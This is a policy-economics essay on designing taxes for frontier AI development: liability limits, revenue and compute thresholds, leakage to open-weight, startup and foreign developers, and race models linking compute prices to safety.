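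The model in the first example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $300 billion in damage, and $40 million of safeguards would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. A developer with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, so it expects to pay $50,000 in damages without the safeguards and $5,000 with them. Spending $40 million on the safeguards would therefore save the developer $45,000 in expected damages.

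A developer with $100 billion in assets expects to pay $100 million in damages without the safeguards and $10 million with them, so it buys them to cut its expected damages by $90 million. Liability therefore makes the rich developer careful, but also leaves it with a much larger expected bill than the poor developer has. If the two would otherwise earn the same, stricter liability would push the rich developer out first.

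The government collects an advance tax before any disaster, so it doesn't have to rely on what money the developer has left afterward. If the tax equals the expected harm, the poor developer must pay $300 million before building the model without safeguards. It has $50 million and expects to earn only $100 million, so nobody would lend it the rest. Even the flat $50 million charge on compute would take everything it has. Regulators of mining and oil drilling require companies to post bonds for a similar reason.

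In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Guerreiro and colleagues compare charging developers for damage after it happens with charging them for expected damage in advance. They assume that developers and the government agree about the risk and that a developer can never pay more than its sales revenue. When the government charges after the damage, developers release too many moderately dangerous products, because they ignore damage beyond what they can be made to pay. When it charges in advance, they make the right decision about full release, because the tax takes all the revenue from a product if its expected damage exceeds that revenue, which leaves no reason to release it. In earlier trials, however, developers still test products on too many people under the advance tax, because a developer that has already lost all its revenue to the tax pays nothing more for the extra harm.

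Collecting the tax in advance can also stop a careful developer that is short of cash. If the poor developer in the example adds safeguards, it needs $30 million for the tax and $40 million for the safeguards, which is $20 million more than it has. The project would still be profitable after the tax, but investors may refuse to cover the shortfall if they can't verify that the safeguards work. Boadway and Keen run into the same problem with one scheme for correcting their loan market. The scheme taxes every entrepreneur at the start and rewards the successful ones later, but the initial tax is larger than the loan, so anyone who could pay it would not have needed to borrow.

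A developer that can afford the tax may have less reason to be careful after paying it. Suppose a firm has $80 million and runs a 10% risk of causing at least that much damage. Its expected loss is $8 million, so it would pay $4 million for a safeguard that removes the risk. If a flat tax first takes $50 million, the firm has only $30 million left to lose, its expected loss falls to $3 million, and the safeguard is no longer worth buying. Stiglitz and Weiss find a similar effect in lending, where higher interest rates lead borrowers to choose projects that are less likely to succeed but pay more if they do.

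Compulsory insurance would avoid some of this, because an insurer able to pay large claims would charge careless developers more. Guerreiro and colleagues list it among the tools that work better than damages paid after the harm when firms have little money. But they note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies.

### Do careless entrants lack capital?

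The claim that a tax would stop careless entrants first usually depends on their having the least capital. Many do, but some of the best-known new laboratories of 2025 and 2026 had plenty of money and little or no revenue.

Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. Neither company had released a product when it raised the money. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build frontier open-weight models, and AMI Labs, co-founded by Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

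A company that had raised $2 billion and spent $500 million on compute would owe $50 million under a 10% tax on compute. That is 2.5% of what it had raised, so it would not run out of cash. Its investors also evidently expect a very large prize, since they valued the company at $12 billion when it had no sales. By the participation rule, a firm like this has a wide margin, and a modest tax would not stop it.

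These investments don't show that careless entrants are rich, because they don't show how careful each laboratory is. Safe Superintelligence, for example, describes safety as its whole purpose. The founders could also raise so much partly because they were famous. Entrants that fail to raise money get less attention, and a tax might well stop some of them. But they are also less likely to reach the frontier without a tax, so stopping them would reduce risk less than stopping the same number of well-funded entrants.

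Funding could also run out. A laboratory without revenue depends on its next round of investment, while a company like Google can pay for research from its other businesses. A tax that investors barely notice in a boom could end a startup in a slump. The order in which developers leave might therefore change with the financial markets, even if no developer became more or less careful.

A startup with $2 billion might be able to pay a tax, but it could cover less than 1% of the damage from a $300 billion disaster. It is therefore judgment-proof for the worst harms, and a government that wants it to pay for the risk has to collect in advance. Large companies could cover an accident that would bankrupt a startup, but a sufficiently bad catastrophe would exceed the assets of every developer, careful or careless.

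### When the government cannot see what developers believe

Even a developer that could pay for all the harm it causes may not respond to a tax as the government intends. The main part of Guerreiro and colleagues' paper sets limited liability aside and focuses on disagreement about the harm. In their model, developers are less worried than the rest of society, or at most equally worried, and the government can't observe what each developer thinks.

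A charge for actual damage fails because a developer that is optimistic about the risk expects to pay less. In the $300 billion example, the government puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected charge $300 million. A developer that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 expects to pay $30 million, so it goes ahead if it expects $100 million in profit. The charge therefore deters developers that share the government's concern more than those that don't.

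A tax on expected damage, which the government calculates and collects in advance, does not have this weakness, because the developer owes $300 million whatever it believes. But in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers can also run a trial on a limited number of users before a full release, and under the advance tax they choose trials of the wrong size. Optimists value the trial more because they expect good results, so they include more users than is best for society, while pessimists include too few. To correct this, the government would have to charge optimists more, and every developer would then claim to be a pessimist. Since the government can't observe beliefs, the best it can do is set one rate that suits the average developer.

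In the model, developers bear no more of the harm than a single household does, so differences in their beliefs have little effect on the correct tax at full release. The best tax then is zero if the product is worth releasing and the full price of the product if it isn't. A tax equal to the full price makes every developer withdraw, so the careful ones do not leave first. Only a tax between these extremes makes some developers withdraw while others stay, depending on how much harm they expect to bear.

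Their alternative is a two-stage policy. The government first decides whether the product is safe enough to release immediately. If not, it sets a maximum number of users for a trial. Every developer is at least as optimistic as the government and bears less of the harm than society does, so they would all like a larger trial and choose the maximum. The government therefore doesn't have to know who the optimists are. It then uses the results of the trial to permit a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. In the model, this produces the best possible outcome. A tax could achieve the same thing only if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved number of users, which would make it work like a limit.

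Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected users access to Claude Mythos so that it could learn about the risks before a wider release. In the paper's theoretical model, a developer runs such a trial voluntarily if it bears enough of the harm it expects. The required trial is for developers that would otherwise skip it or make it too large.

The result depends on assumptions that fit some AI risks better than others. It assumes a single developer, so there is no race for the policy to address. Choi and colleagues add a rival and find that competition alone can cause developers to release too early, which they consider a separate reason for regulation. The result also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. That is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but limiting the number of users offers much less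 protection against a system that escapes control during training or a single user who designs a pathogen with it.

The trial is also useful only if the government can act on what it learns. If a release is irreversible, the two stages become one decision, and the government must allow or forbid the product at the start. Publishing an open-weight model is irreversible because the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

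## Who could carry on frontier work without paying?

A developer can take over the work that a tax discourages only if it can do frontier work and pays little or no tax. Four groups might meet both conditions: firms below the threshold, well-funded laboratories with little revenue, open-weight projects, and developers abroad.

A single company can belong to all four. Z.ai, a Beijing company that publishes its models' parameters, had $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the U.S. government. Z.ai went public in January 2026 with a market value of $7 billion, and in June it released what CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

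### Firms below the threshold

Depending on how the tax is designed, a firm that crosses the threshold owes tax either on everything it earns or, as with income tax brackets, only on the part above the threshold. The difference matters most to a firm just below the threshold.

Suppose a government taxes revenue at 5% once a firm's revenue passes $200 million. A developer has $199 million in revenue and, before the tax, makes 20 cents of profit on every dollar.

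| Revenue | Profit before tax | Profit if the tax covers all revenue | Profit if it covers only the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $199 million | $39.8 million | $39.8 million | $39.8 million |
| $210 million | $42.0 million | $31.5 million | $41.5 million |
| $265 million | $53.0 million | $39.8 million | $49.8 million |
| $400 million | $80.0 million | $60.0 million | $70.0 million |

If the tax covers all revenue, growing from $199 million to $210 million costs the firm $8.3 million in profit, and its profit doesn't recover until revenue reaches about $265 million. If the tax covers only revenue above the threshold, the same growth adds $1.7 million to profit, so the firm has no reason to stay below the threshold. Taxing only the excess loses the government very little, because most of the money comes from large firms. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $990 million instead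 of $1 billion.

The Sanders bill has a much steeper cliff, because a company that crosses its $200 million line gives up half its shares. If the company is worth $3 billion at that point, its existing owners gain from crossing the line only if the company's value then rises above $6 billion.

A firm that stays below a revenue threshold may not do any less frontier work. To stay under it, a developer with patient investors could turn customers away for a year and use the spare chips to train its next model. A revenue tax that jumps at a threshold could therefore push a small developer away from sales and toward research, even though the tax is meant to discourage dangerous development.

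Fast growth weakens this incentive. A firm that doubles its revenue from $150 million to $300 million gets past the unprofitable stretch in one year, and its profit rises from $30 million to $45 million even if the tax applies to all its revenue. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. By August 2026 its sales had reportedly reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article about Z.ai's next model. A company growing that fast would be very unlikely to hold its revenue at $199 million to avoid the tax.

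A revenue threshold that exempts small businesses from the tax can also exempt serious competitors while they catch up. Based on its 2025 revenue, Z.ai would have been below a $200 million threshold when it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI found about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

### Why a fixed compute line covers less each year

A government could instead set the threshold by compute and tax only models trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. Revenue would then be irrelevant. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so each year they could reach more of the dangerous capabilities without crossing a fixed threshold.

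Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart on the index.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Index score | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | No |
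| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 141 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No |

Moonshot, a Chinese company, would have owed nothing for training Kimi K2.5 under a tax that started at 10^25 operations. The same tax would have covered GPT-4, a model from 2023, even though Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher with about a quarter of the compute.

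The speed of the decline is much less certain than its direction. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 about 21 months later with less than a sixth of the compute, so between those two models the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh of the compute. At that pace, the requirement would fall more than a hundredfold a year, which is not believable. The comparison may mislead because Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed, and Moonshot could learn from models already on the market.

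The savings also depend on the skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. To reach a given score, they need several times less initial training compute on a test of graduate-level science, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. The article offers a weak guess of a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills.

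Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 operations of compute today. In two years, it would take about 1.1 × 10^24 if the requirement falls threefold a year, or 10^23 if it falls tenfold a year. To keep covering that capability, the government would have to lower the tax's compute threshold, but it wouldn't know by how much.

A fixed compute threshold would still cover the leading developers as long as they keep training larger models. It would eventually stop covering followers, who reach last year's capabilities with less compute. How much that matters depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the first developer to reach a capability or from everyone who has it.

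Efficiency also reduces the tax bill of a developer above the tax threshold. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for a tax on tokens, gives the example of a company that halves the computing its model needs to write the code for a website. A tax on computing operations would then raise half as much for the same website, while a tax on tokens would raise as much as before.

### Thresholds in AI safety law

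AI safety laws already draw lines like these, and a tax could borrow them.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | What the lines trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | 10^25 operations | None | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | Basic reporting above the compute line, and a published safety framework above both |
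| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | Safety plans and incident reports, from January 2027 |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones and applies regardless of company size. California includes affiliates' revenue when it measures a developer's size, so a large company can't avoid the stricter duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

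Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took more computing than the European threshold but less than the American ones. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, above all of the thresholds, yet it scored 147 against GPT-5's 150. If the estimates are right, a tax starting at 10^26 would have applied to Grok 4 but not to GPT-5, which was at least as capable. An official count might differ from Epoch's because California also includes computing used for later fine-tuning.

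Under a safety law, these mistakes mean some developers publish less than they should. A tax with the same thresholds would also give those developers a cost advantage.

### Laboratories with money but little revenue

Startups like Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions before selling anything, would owe nothing under a tax on revenue. California's revenue threshold for stricter duties leaves the same gap, since a startup with no sales could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have only the lighter duties. A charge on compute use would apply to that startup in full.

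These laboratories might even gain from a revenue tax on their larger competitors. If the big developers cut back, they would rent fewer machines and the price of computing would fall. If it fell by 5%, a laboratory with a $500 million budget could buy about 5% more.

It is less clear whether the extra computing would amount to frontier work. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. AI laboratories spend most of their compute budgets on experiments and a smaller part on the final training run. A startup with $2 billion might therefore afford one very large run but not the years of trial and error behind a leading model.

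But Z.ai came within about six months of the frontier with a small fraction of Anthropic's compute. A startup with similar resources and equally good staff could probably do the same, though overtaking the leaders would be harder. Not all startups are trying to overtake them. Thinking Machines has released Inkling-Small, which can run on a single high-end chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It is a product for customers who want a cheap model, though one release is little evidence of what else the company is training.

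### How far behind are open-weight models?

Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers with hundreds of models, gives an idea of how much open-weight use a revenue tax would miss. According to Tom's Hardware, eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. In mid-2025, however, closed models accounted for 96% of model providers' revenue there. The figures are from different dates, so the comparison is inexact.

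Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to score higher than the older model, the 2026 lag was six months.

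In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole computer networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but in the network attacks it got only about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

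Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) are newer measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Raschka counts the days an open-weight model took to reach an earlier frontier score. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has also estimated the lag, using the length of the tasks that models can complete.

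| Measurement | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |

These developers are close enough to count as doing frontier work, but how far they lag depends on the skill. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading American models at building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best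 American models reached 28.5. On a test with 41 software vulnerabilities, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of them. The cyber results are more relevant here than the website results because the ability to break into computers is one of the dangers a risk tax would target.

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which developers can practice for, and that leading laboratories don't always release their best models. Interconnects says that OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days. Comparing released models therefore leaves out part of the leaders' head start.

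The strongest open-weight models also need far more hardware than a laptop. Mozilla lists 64 or more specialized chips for running Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores about 10 points lower on a widely used index. Most people who use the largest models will access them through a data center, where a tax on computing could still apply.

An open-weight developer can also be a very large taxpayer. Amazon, which develops Ergo, would owe a tax on its total revenue even if Ergo earned nothing.

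### Would open-weight developers slow down too?

If open-weight developers depend on the leaders' progress, a tax on the leaders slows both. Suppose a leader would reach a new capability in 12 months and an open-weight developer in 18. A tax then delays the leader by 4 months, to month 16.

If the follower depends entirely on the leader, it also loses 4 months and arrives in month 22. If half the delay is passed on, it arrives in month 20. If it doesn't depend on the leader at all, it still arrives in month 18, only 2 months behind the leader, and any tax that delayed the leader by more than 6 months would put the follower in front.

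Epoch AI describes two ways in which followers depend on leaders. They copy the leaders' ideas, and they train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is often called distillation. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

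Epoch doubts that copying ideas helps followers much more than leaders, since leaders read the followers' papers too. It thinks distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is more useful and might shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold, but probably not close it. Leaders could keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. If a tax on sales made them do that more often, followers would have less to learn from.

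An Interconnects article gives distillation a smaller role. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the base model of GLM-5.2 by extending the later stages of training, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and getting feedback. A developer can't copy the practice tasks, or the systems for running them at scale, from another model's answers. The article credits Z.ai's success mainly to skilled staff, quick releases and a focus on coding.

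Chinese laboratories may depend partly on what the leading American laboratories buy. According to Interconnects, American data companies have been selling to Chinese laboratories, which may be buying many of the same practice tasks as the American leaders. If a tax made the American laboratories buy fewer tasks, the suppliers might develop fewer, leaving Chinese laboratories with fewer to buy as well.

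Followers have stayed three or four months behind the leaders on Epoch's index since 2023. This steady lag could mean that the leaders set the followers' pace, or that both groups improve because they read the same research and buy better chips every year. Telling these explanations apart would require observing what followers do when the leaders slow down for a long time.

I can't confidently estimate from this evidence how much the followers depend on the leaders, but any delay to the leaders would probably delay the followers somewhat.

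That would lower leakage, and a follower that depended heavily enough on the leaders would do less frontier work after the tax than before.

### Who pays when others modify a published model?

Once a developer publishes a model, other companies can build on it. Cursor, an American company that sells a coding assistant, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. A government could try to tax the original developer, the company that modified the model, the data center that runs it, or the customer.

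The original developer is the natural choice for a tax on expected harm, because it made the irreversible decision to publish the model. The government could charge the developer at publication for all the harm the government expects from later versions. That would work for Amazon, but US or EU authorities have little power over a Chinese developer with no local sales.

A company that modifies an existing model is easier to tax if it sells a product, as Cursor does. One way to decide when it counts as a developer is to use the test in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which give a company a provider's duties if it modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations.

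A compute test like this misses some of the most dangerous changes. AISI notes that anyone with a model's parameters can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Doing so adds a great deal of risk but takes so little computing that it would fall far below the one-third threshold.

Data centers are a more practical place to collect the tax. In the plan by Irwin and colleagues, the cloud company that runs a model counts its tokens and reports the tax due, which would work for both open-weight and closed models. They acknowledge that a company running an open-weight model on its own machines would escape the tax. They suggest research into an international register of advanced chips, which governments could use to see who has enough hardware to run such models. A charge on the machines would not require counting tokens, but small users would probably still not pay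 it.

Voluntary oversight has a similar gap. The White House's framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models did not cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Could developers abroad take over the work?

China has the strongest developers outside the United States, and most of them also publish open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder pointed out that an independent index showed it holding steady.

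An American tax on data centers would not cover a Chinese developer's training at home. Irwin and colleagues would charge a token tax based on where people use the model, not where the machines are, so it would apply to the developer's sales to American customers. That would stop the developer from undercutting its American competitors in the United States, but the developer would still have an advantage everywhere else.

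For leakage to rise, foreign developers would also have to do more frontier work than they would have without the tax, and they need chips for that. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip production is behind. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though it is less sure about the longer run. A Chinese developer that already wants more chips than it can get can't expand much when an American competitor cuts back.

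More sales could still help Chinese developers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. If an American tax raised Anthropic's prices, some customers would switch to these models, giving Chinese developers more money for research, staff and whatever computing they could rent or buy.

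Companies such as France's Mistral, which the export controls don't restrict, could buy the chips that American developers no longer wanted. But they are further from the frontier than the foreign developers that the controls do restrict. For the next few years, the most capable foreign developers therefore have the least room to expand. Looser export controls would change this quickly.

### Would taxed developers move abroad?

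A developer could also keep working and move somewhere with lower taxes. Irwin and colleagues treat this as a serious objection to their proposal. They write that innovative firms are likely to move to countries with lower marginal tax rates, and cite a 2016 study by Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva.

That study, *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, is weak evidence about AI laboratories because it is about individual people. An inventor who moves to a country with lower income tax keeps more of her pay. A tax on computing doesn't change a researcher's income tax, and a laboratory deciding whether to move has to consider its buildings, suppliers and customers as well as its staff.

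What a developer would have to move depends on the tax base.

| Tax base | What would have to move |
|---|---|
| Compute or electricity | The data centers that train and run its models |
| Tokens, charged where people use them | Its customers |
| Profits or company shares | Its legal home, and perhaps its headquarters |

A tax on tokens gives developers the least reason to leave, because customers rarely move to lower an AI company's taxes. But it also doesn't tax most training.

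A tax on compute gives developers more reason to relocate, but data centers and their power connections are hard to move. Leading developers will soon have data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI. A new tax would first affect where companies build their next data centers. They would need a country with enough electricity and permission to import the chips, and export controls rule some countries out. Relocation would therefore start slowly and increase over the years as new data centers replaced old ones.

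Researchers keep a laboratory's headquarters in place, but not necessarily its training. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But researchers don't have to live near the machines, so a laboratory can keep its staff in San Francisco and train its models on another continent.

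Relocation is also less dangerous than losing the work to a careless competitor. In the earlier example, leakage raised total risk from $80 million to $85 million. If the careful developer had instead moved its 10 units of work abroad and kept its methods, total risk would have stayed at $80 million. The tax would not have reduced risk, but it would have increased it only if the new host country supervised the developer less closely or the developer became less careful there.

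## What do models of AI races predict when developers differ in caution?

An untaxed developer may choose not to take over a rival's work even if it has the chips and money to do so. It may also become more or less careful once the rival slows down. Economists study such decisions with models of races, in which each developer picks the strategy that is best for itself, given what the others do. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium when no developer could do better by changing only its own.

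### How the price of compute affects safety

Jensen and colleagues' model is the closest to an AI risk tax, because its developers buy compute at a price that a government could change. Each developer decides how much to buy and how to split it between performance and safety. Two formulas turn compute into results:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

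A and B are the developer's productivity in safety and performance research. The exponents α and β set how quickly results grow with compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its performance.

The last parameter, θ, is the safety-performance tradeoff, or how much more expensive a given level of safety becomes as performance increases. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on it. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. θ could be negative in a market where only safe products sell, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a possible example.

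In these formulas, a developer's safety is its odds of avoiding a disaster. A safety of 4 means 4-to-1 odds, or an 80% chance.

As before, a developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance. The winner collects a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, which cancels the prize and costs each developer an amount d. If any developer can cause the disaster, a developer's expected payoff is

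(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − cost of compute

Spending on performance improves the chance of winning but, if θ is positive, also makes a disaster more likely.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes the race safer only if θ > α ÷ β. When compute costs more, developers buy less of it for both safety research and performance. The first cut makes their systems more dangerous, while the second makes them weaker and therefore easier to keep safe. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ), so spending less on both makes it safer only when θβ is greater than α.

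Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1, and each developer starts with a safety of 4. A tax then makes each developer halve both kinds of spending.

| θ | Safety after the tax | Each developer's chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 85% |

A tax on all compute can therefore raise risk even if every developer pays it and no work shifts from one developer to another. This happens when safety depends more on how much developers spend on it than on how capable their systems are.

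Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues mention experiments in which larger language models became harmless about as quickly as they became helpful, which suggests that safety can sometimes improve as fast as performance. But those experiments varied model size, not compute, and a chatbot that refuses harmful requests meets a much weaker standard of safety than a system that nobody can lose control of.

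### Two kinds of careful developer

Jensen and colleagues then let two developers differ in caution. In their model, a developer can be more cautious because it thinks safety is harder to achieve or because it thinks a disaster would cause a larger loss. In the participation rule used earlier, these beliefs correspond roughly to a higher estimated probability of disaster and a larger counted loss.

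In the case where the developers differ in their beliefs, the true value of A is 10. The careful developer knows this, but the careless one believes A is higher and so thinks safety needs few resources. A government halves the price of compute for one of them. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the careless developer is sufficiently overconfident, helping the careful developer is safer, whatever the values of the other parameters. The careless developer invests very little in safety because it thinks little is needed, so making it more likely to win is risky.

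The result fails when the two beliefs are closer together, and helping the careless developer is then sometimes safer. The result also does not hold in general when every developer, not only the winner, can cause a disaster.

When the developers agree about A but one considers disaster worse, helping the less careful developer is often better, because the two respond differently to pressure. If the careful developer gets cheaper compute, the other falls behind and shifts spending from safety to performance to catch up, and the careful developer may not add enough safety to make up for it. If the less careful developer gets the cheaper compute instead, it gains a lead and can spend more on safety, while the careful developer doesn't cut its own safety spending much to compete.

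How far this holds depends on the model's assumptions. In one example, where one developer would lose twice as much from a disaster as the other, helping the less careful developer is safer at every value of θ tested. When Jensen and colleagues make safety research ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, helping the careful developer becomes safer once θ is high enough. In another example, helping the less careful developer is safer at every θ if either developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, helping the less careful developer is safer only at moderately high values of θ.

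### From subsidies to taxes

These cases all involve subsidies, but the comparisons also apply to taxes because developers in the model respond only to the prices they face. Suppose both developers pay $2 for a unit of compute, and a subsidy cuts the careful developer's price to $1. The resulting prices would be the same if both had started at $1 and a tax had raised the careless developer's price to $2.

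So if helping the careful developer is better than helping the careless one when compute costs $2, then taxing the careless developer is better than taxing the careful one when compute costs $1. When the rival is badly overconfident, this supports the worry about taxing careful developers.

By contrast, when developers differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, taxing only the careful developer often leaves the world safer than taxing only the less careful one. The careful developer maintains its safety spending when it falls behind, while a tax on the less careful developer gives it a reason to cut corners on safety.

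Neither result shows that taxing one developer is better than taxing none. Subsidies and taxes are interchangeable only for choosing which developer to target, because the price is $2 without a subsidy but $1 without a tax.

A tax with a high threshold would fall on the most productive developers, whether or not they are careful. Jensen and colleagues also examine a race in which one developer is twice as productive as the other in performance research. When the safety-performance tradeoff is strong, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping the less productive one, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on the leader, which then spends relatively more on safety. Taxing the leader would therefore make the race more dangerous than taxing the follower would, because it would narrow the gap. When the tradeoff is weak and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the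 less productive developer is safer, because a follower that was willing to spend on safety stops doing so as it falls further behind.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster almost impossible, as long as developers lose something when a disaster happens. The rival can no longer compete, so the subsidized developer can spend its nearly free compute on safety. A tax on the rival could not achieve this alone, because the untaxed developer would still pay the old price for compute. The result also requires that the prize not depend on how capable the winning system is.

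Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameters, but did not prove that they always hold. They describe the patterns as robust observations about the model, though a combination they did not test could be an exception.

The larger problem is that developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race, so a tax can't draw in a startup whose competitors owe it or drive out a developer that owes it. Entry and exit are central to the dispute over who would do frontier work after a tax, but the model covers only how established developers adjust.

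### What rivals do when one laboratory slows down

Gan's model leaves out prices but shows how much rivals react. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, while its safety research stays at 5%. When three labs race, each puts half of its compute into capability research, and the dangerous period lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best capability share for the three labs jointly is 0.06%, close to a complete stop, which would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

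Gan compares what happens when one lab adopts a lower share with what happens when a common rule imposes that share on all three.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab almost stops, risk falls by about 27% as much as it would under the common rule. Most of that drop comes from the lab's own slowdown. Under Gan's formula for adding the labs' hazards, risk would fall to about 61% if the rivals kept their research share at 50%, so their reaction accounts for only the last four points of the drop.

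The rivals do not have to react this way. For a small slowdown by one of N equal labs, Gan finds that the others slow down too if

prize for winning ÷ value a lab keeps either way > N × (N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. The value a lab keeps either way is what it would be worth after a race that ends without a catastrophe, even if it lost.

When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But in a race of three or more labs, an extra month's lead also raises each rival's chance of winning by more than it did before, which is a reason to speed up. The reason to slow down matters more when the prize is larger.

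In this model, leakage is more likely when more labs are racing. With two labs, each slows down when the other does, however small the prize. With three labs, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would be worth anyway, and with four labs it must be worth more than eight times as much. If each lab would be worth $100 billion anyway and winning would add $500 billion, two labs would slow down if a third slowed slightly, but three labs would speed up if a fourth slowed slightly.

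In Gan's main scenario, the ratio is exactly 3 for three labs. At that ratio, rivals don't react if one lab slows down slightly, but they do slow down if it slows down a lot, as in the table.

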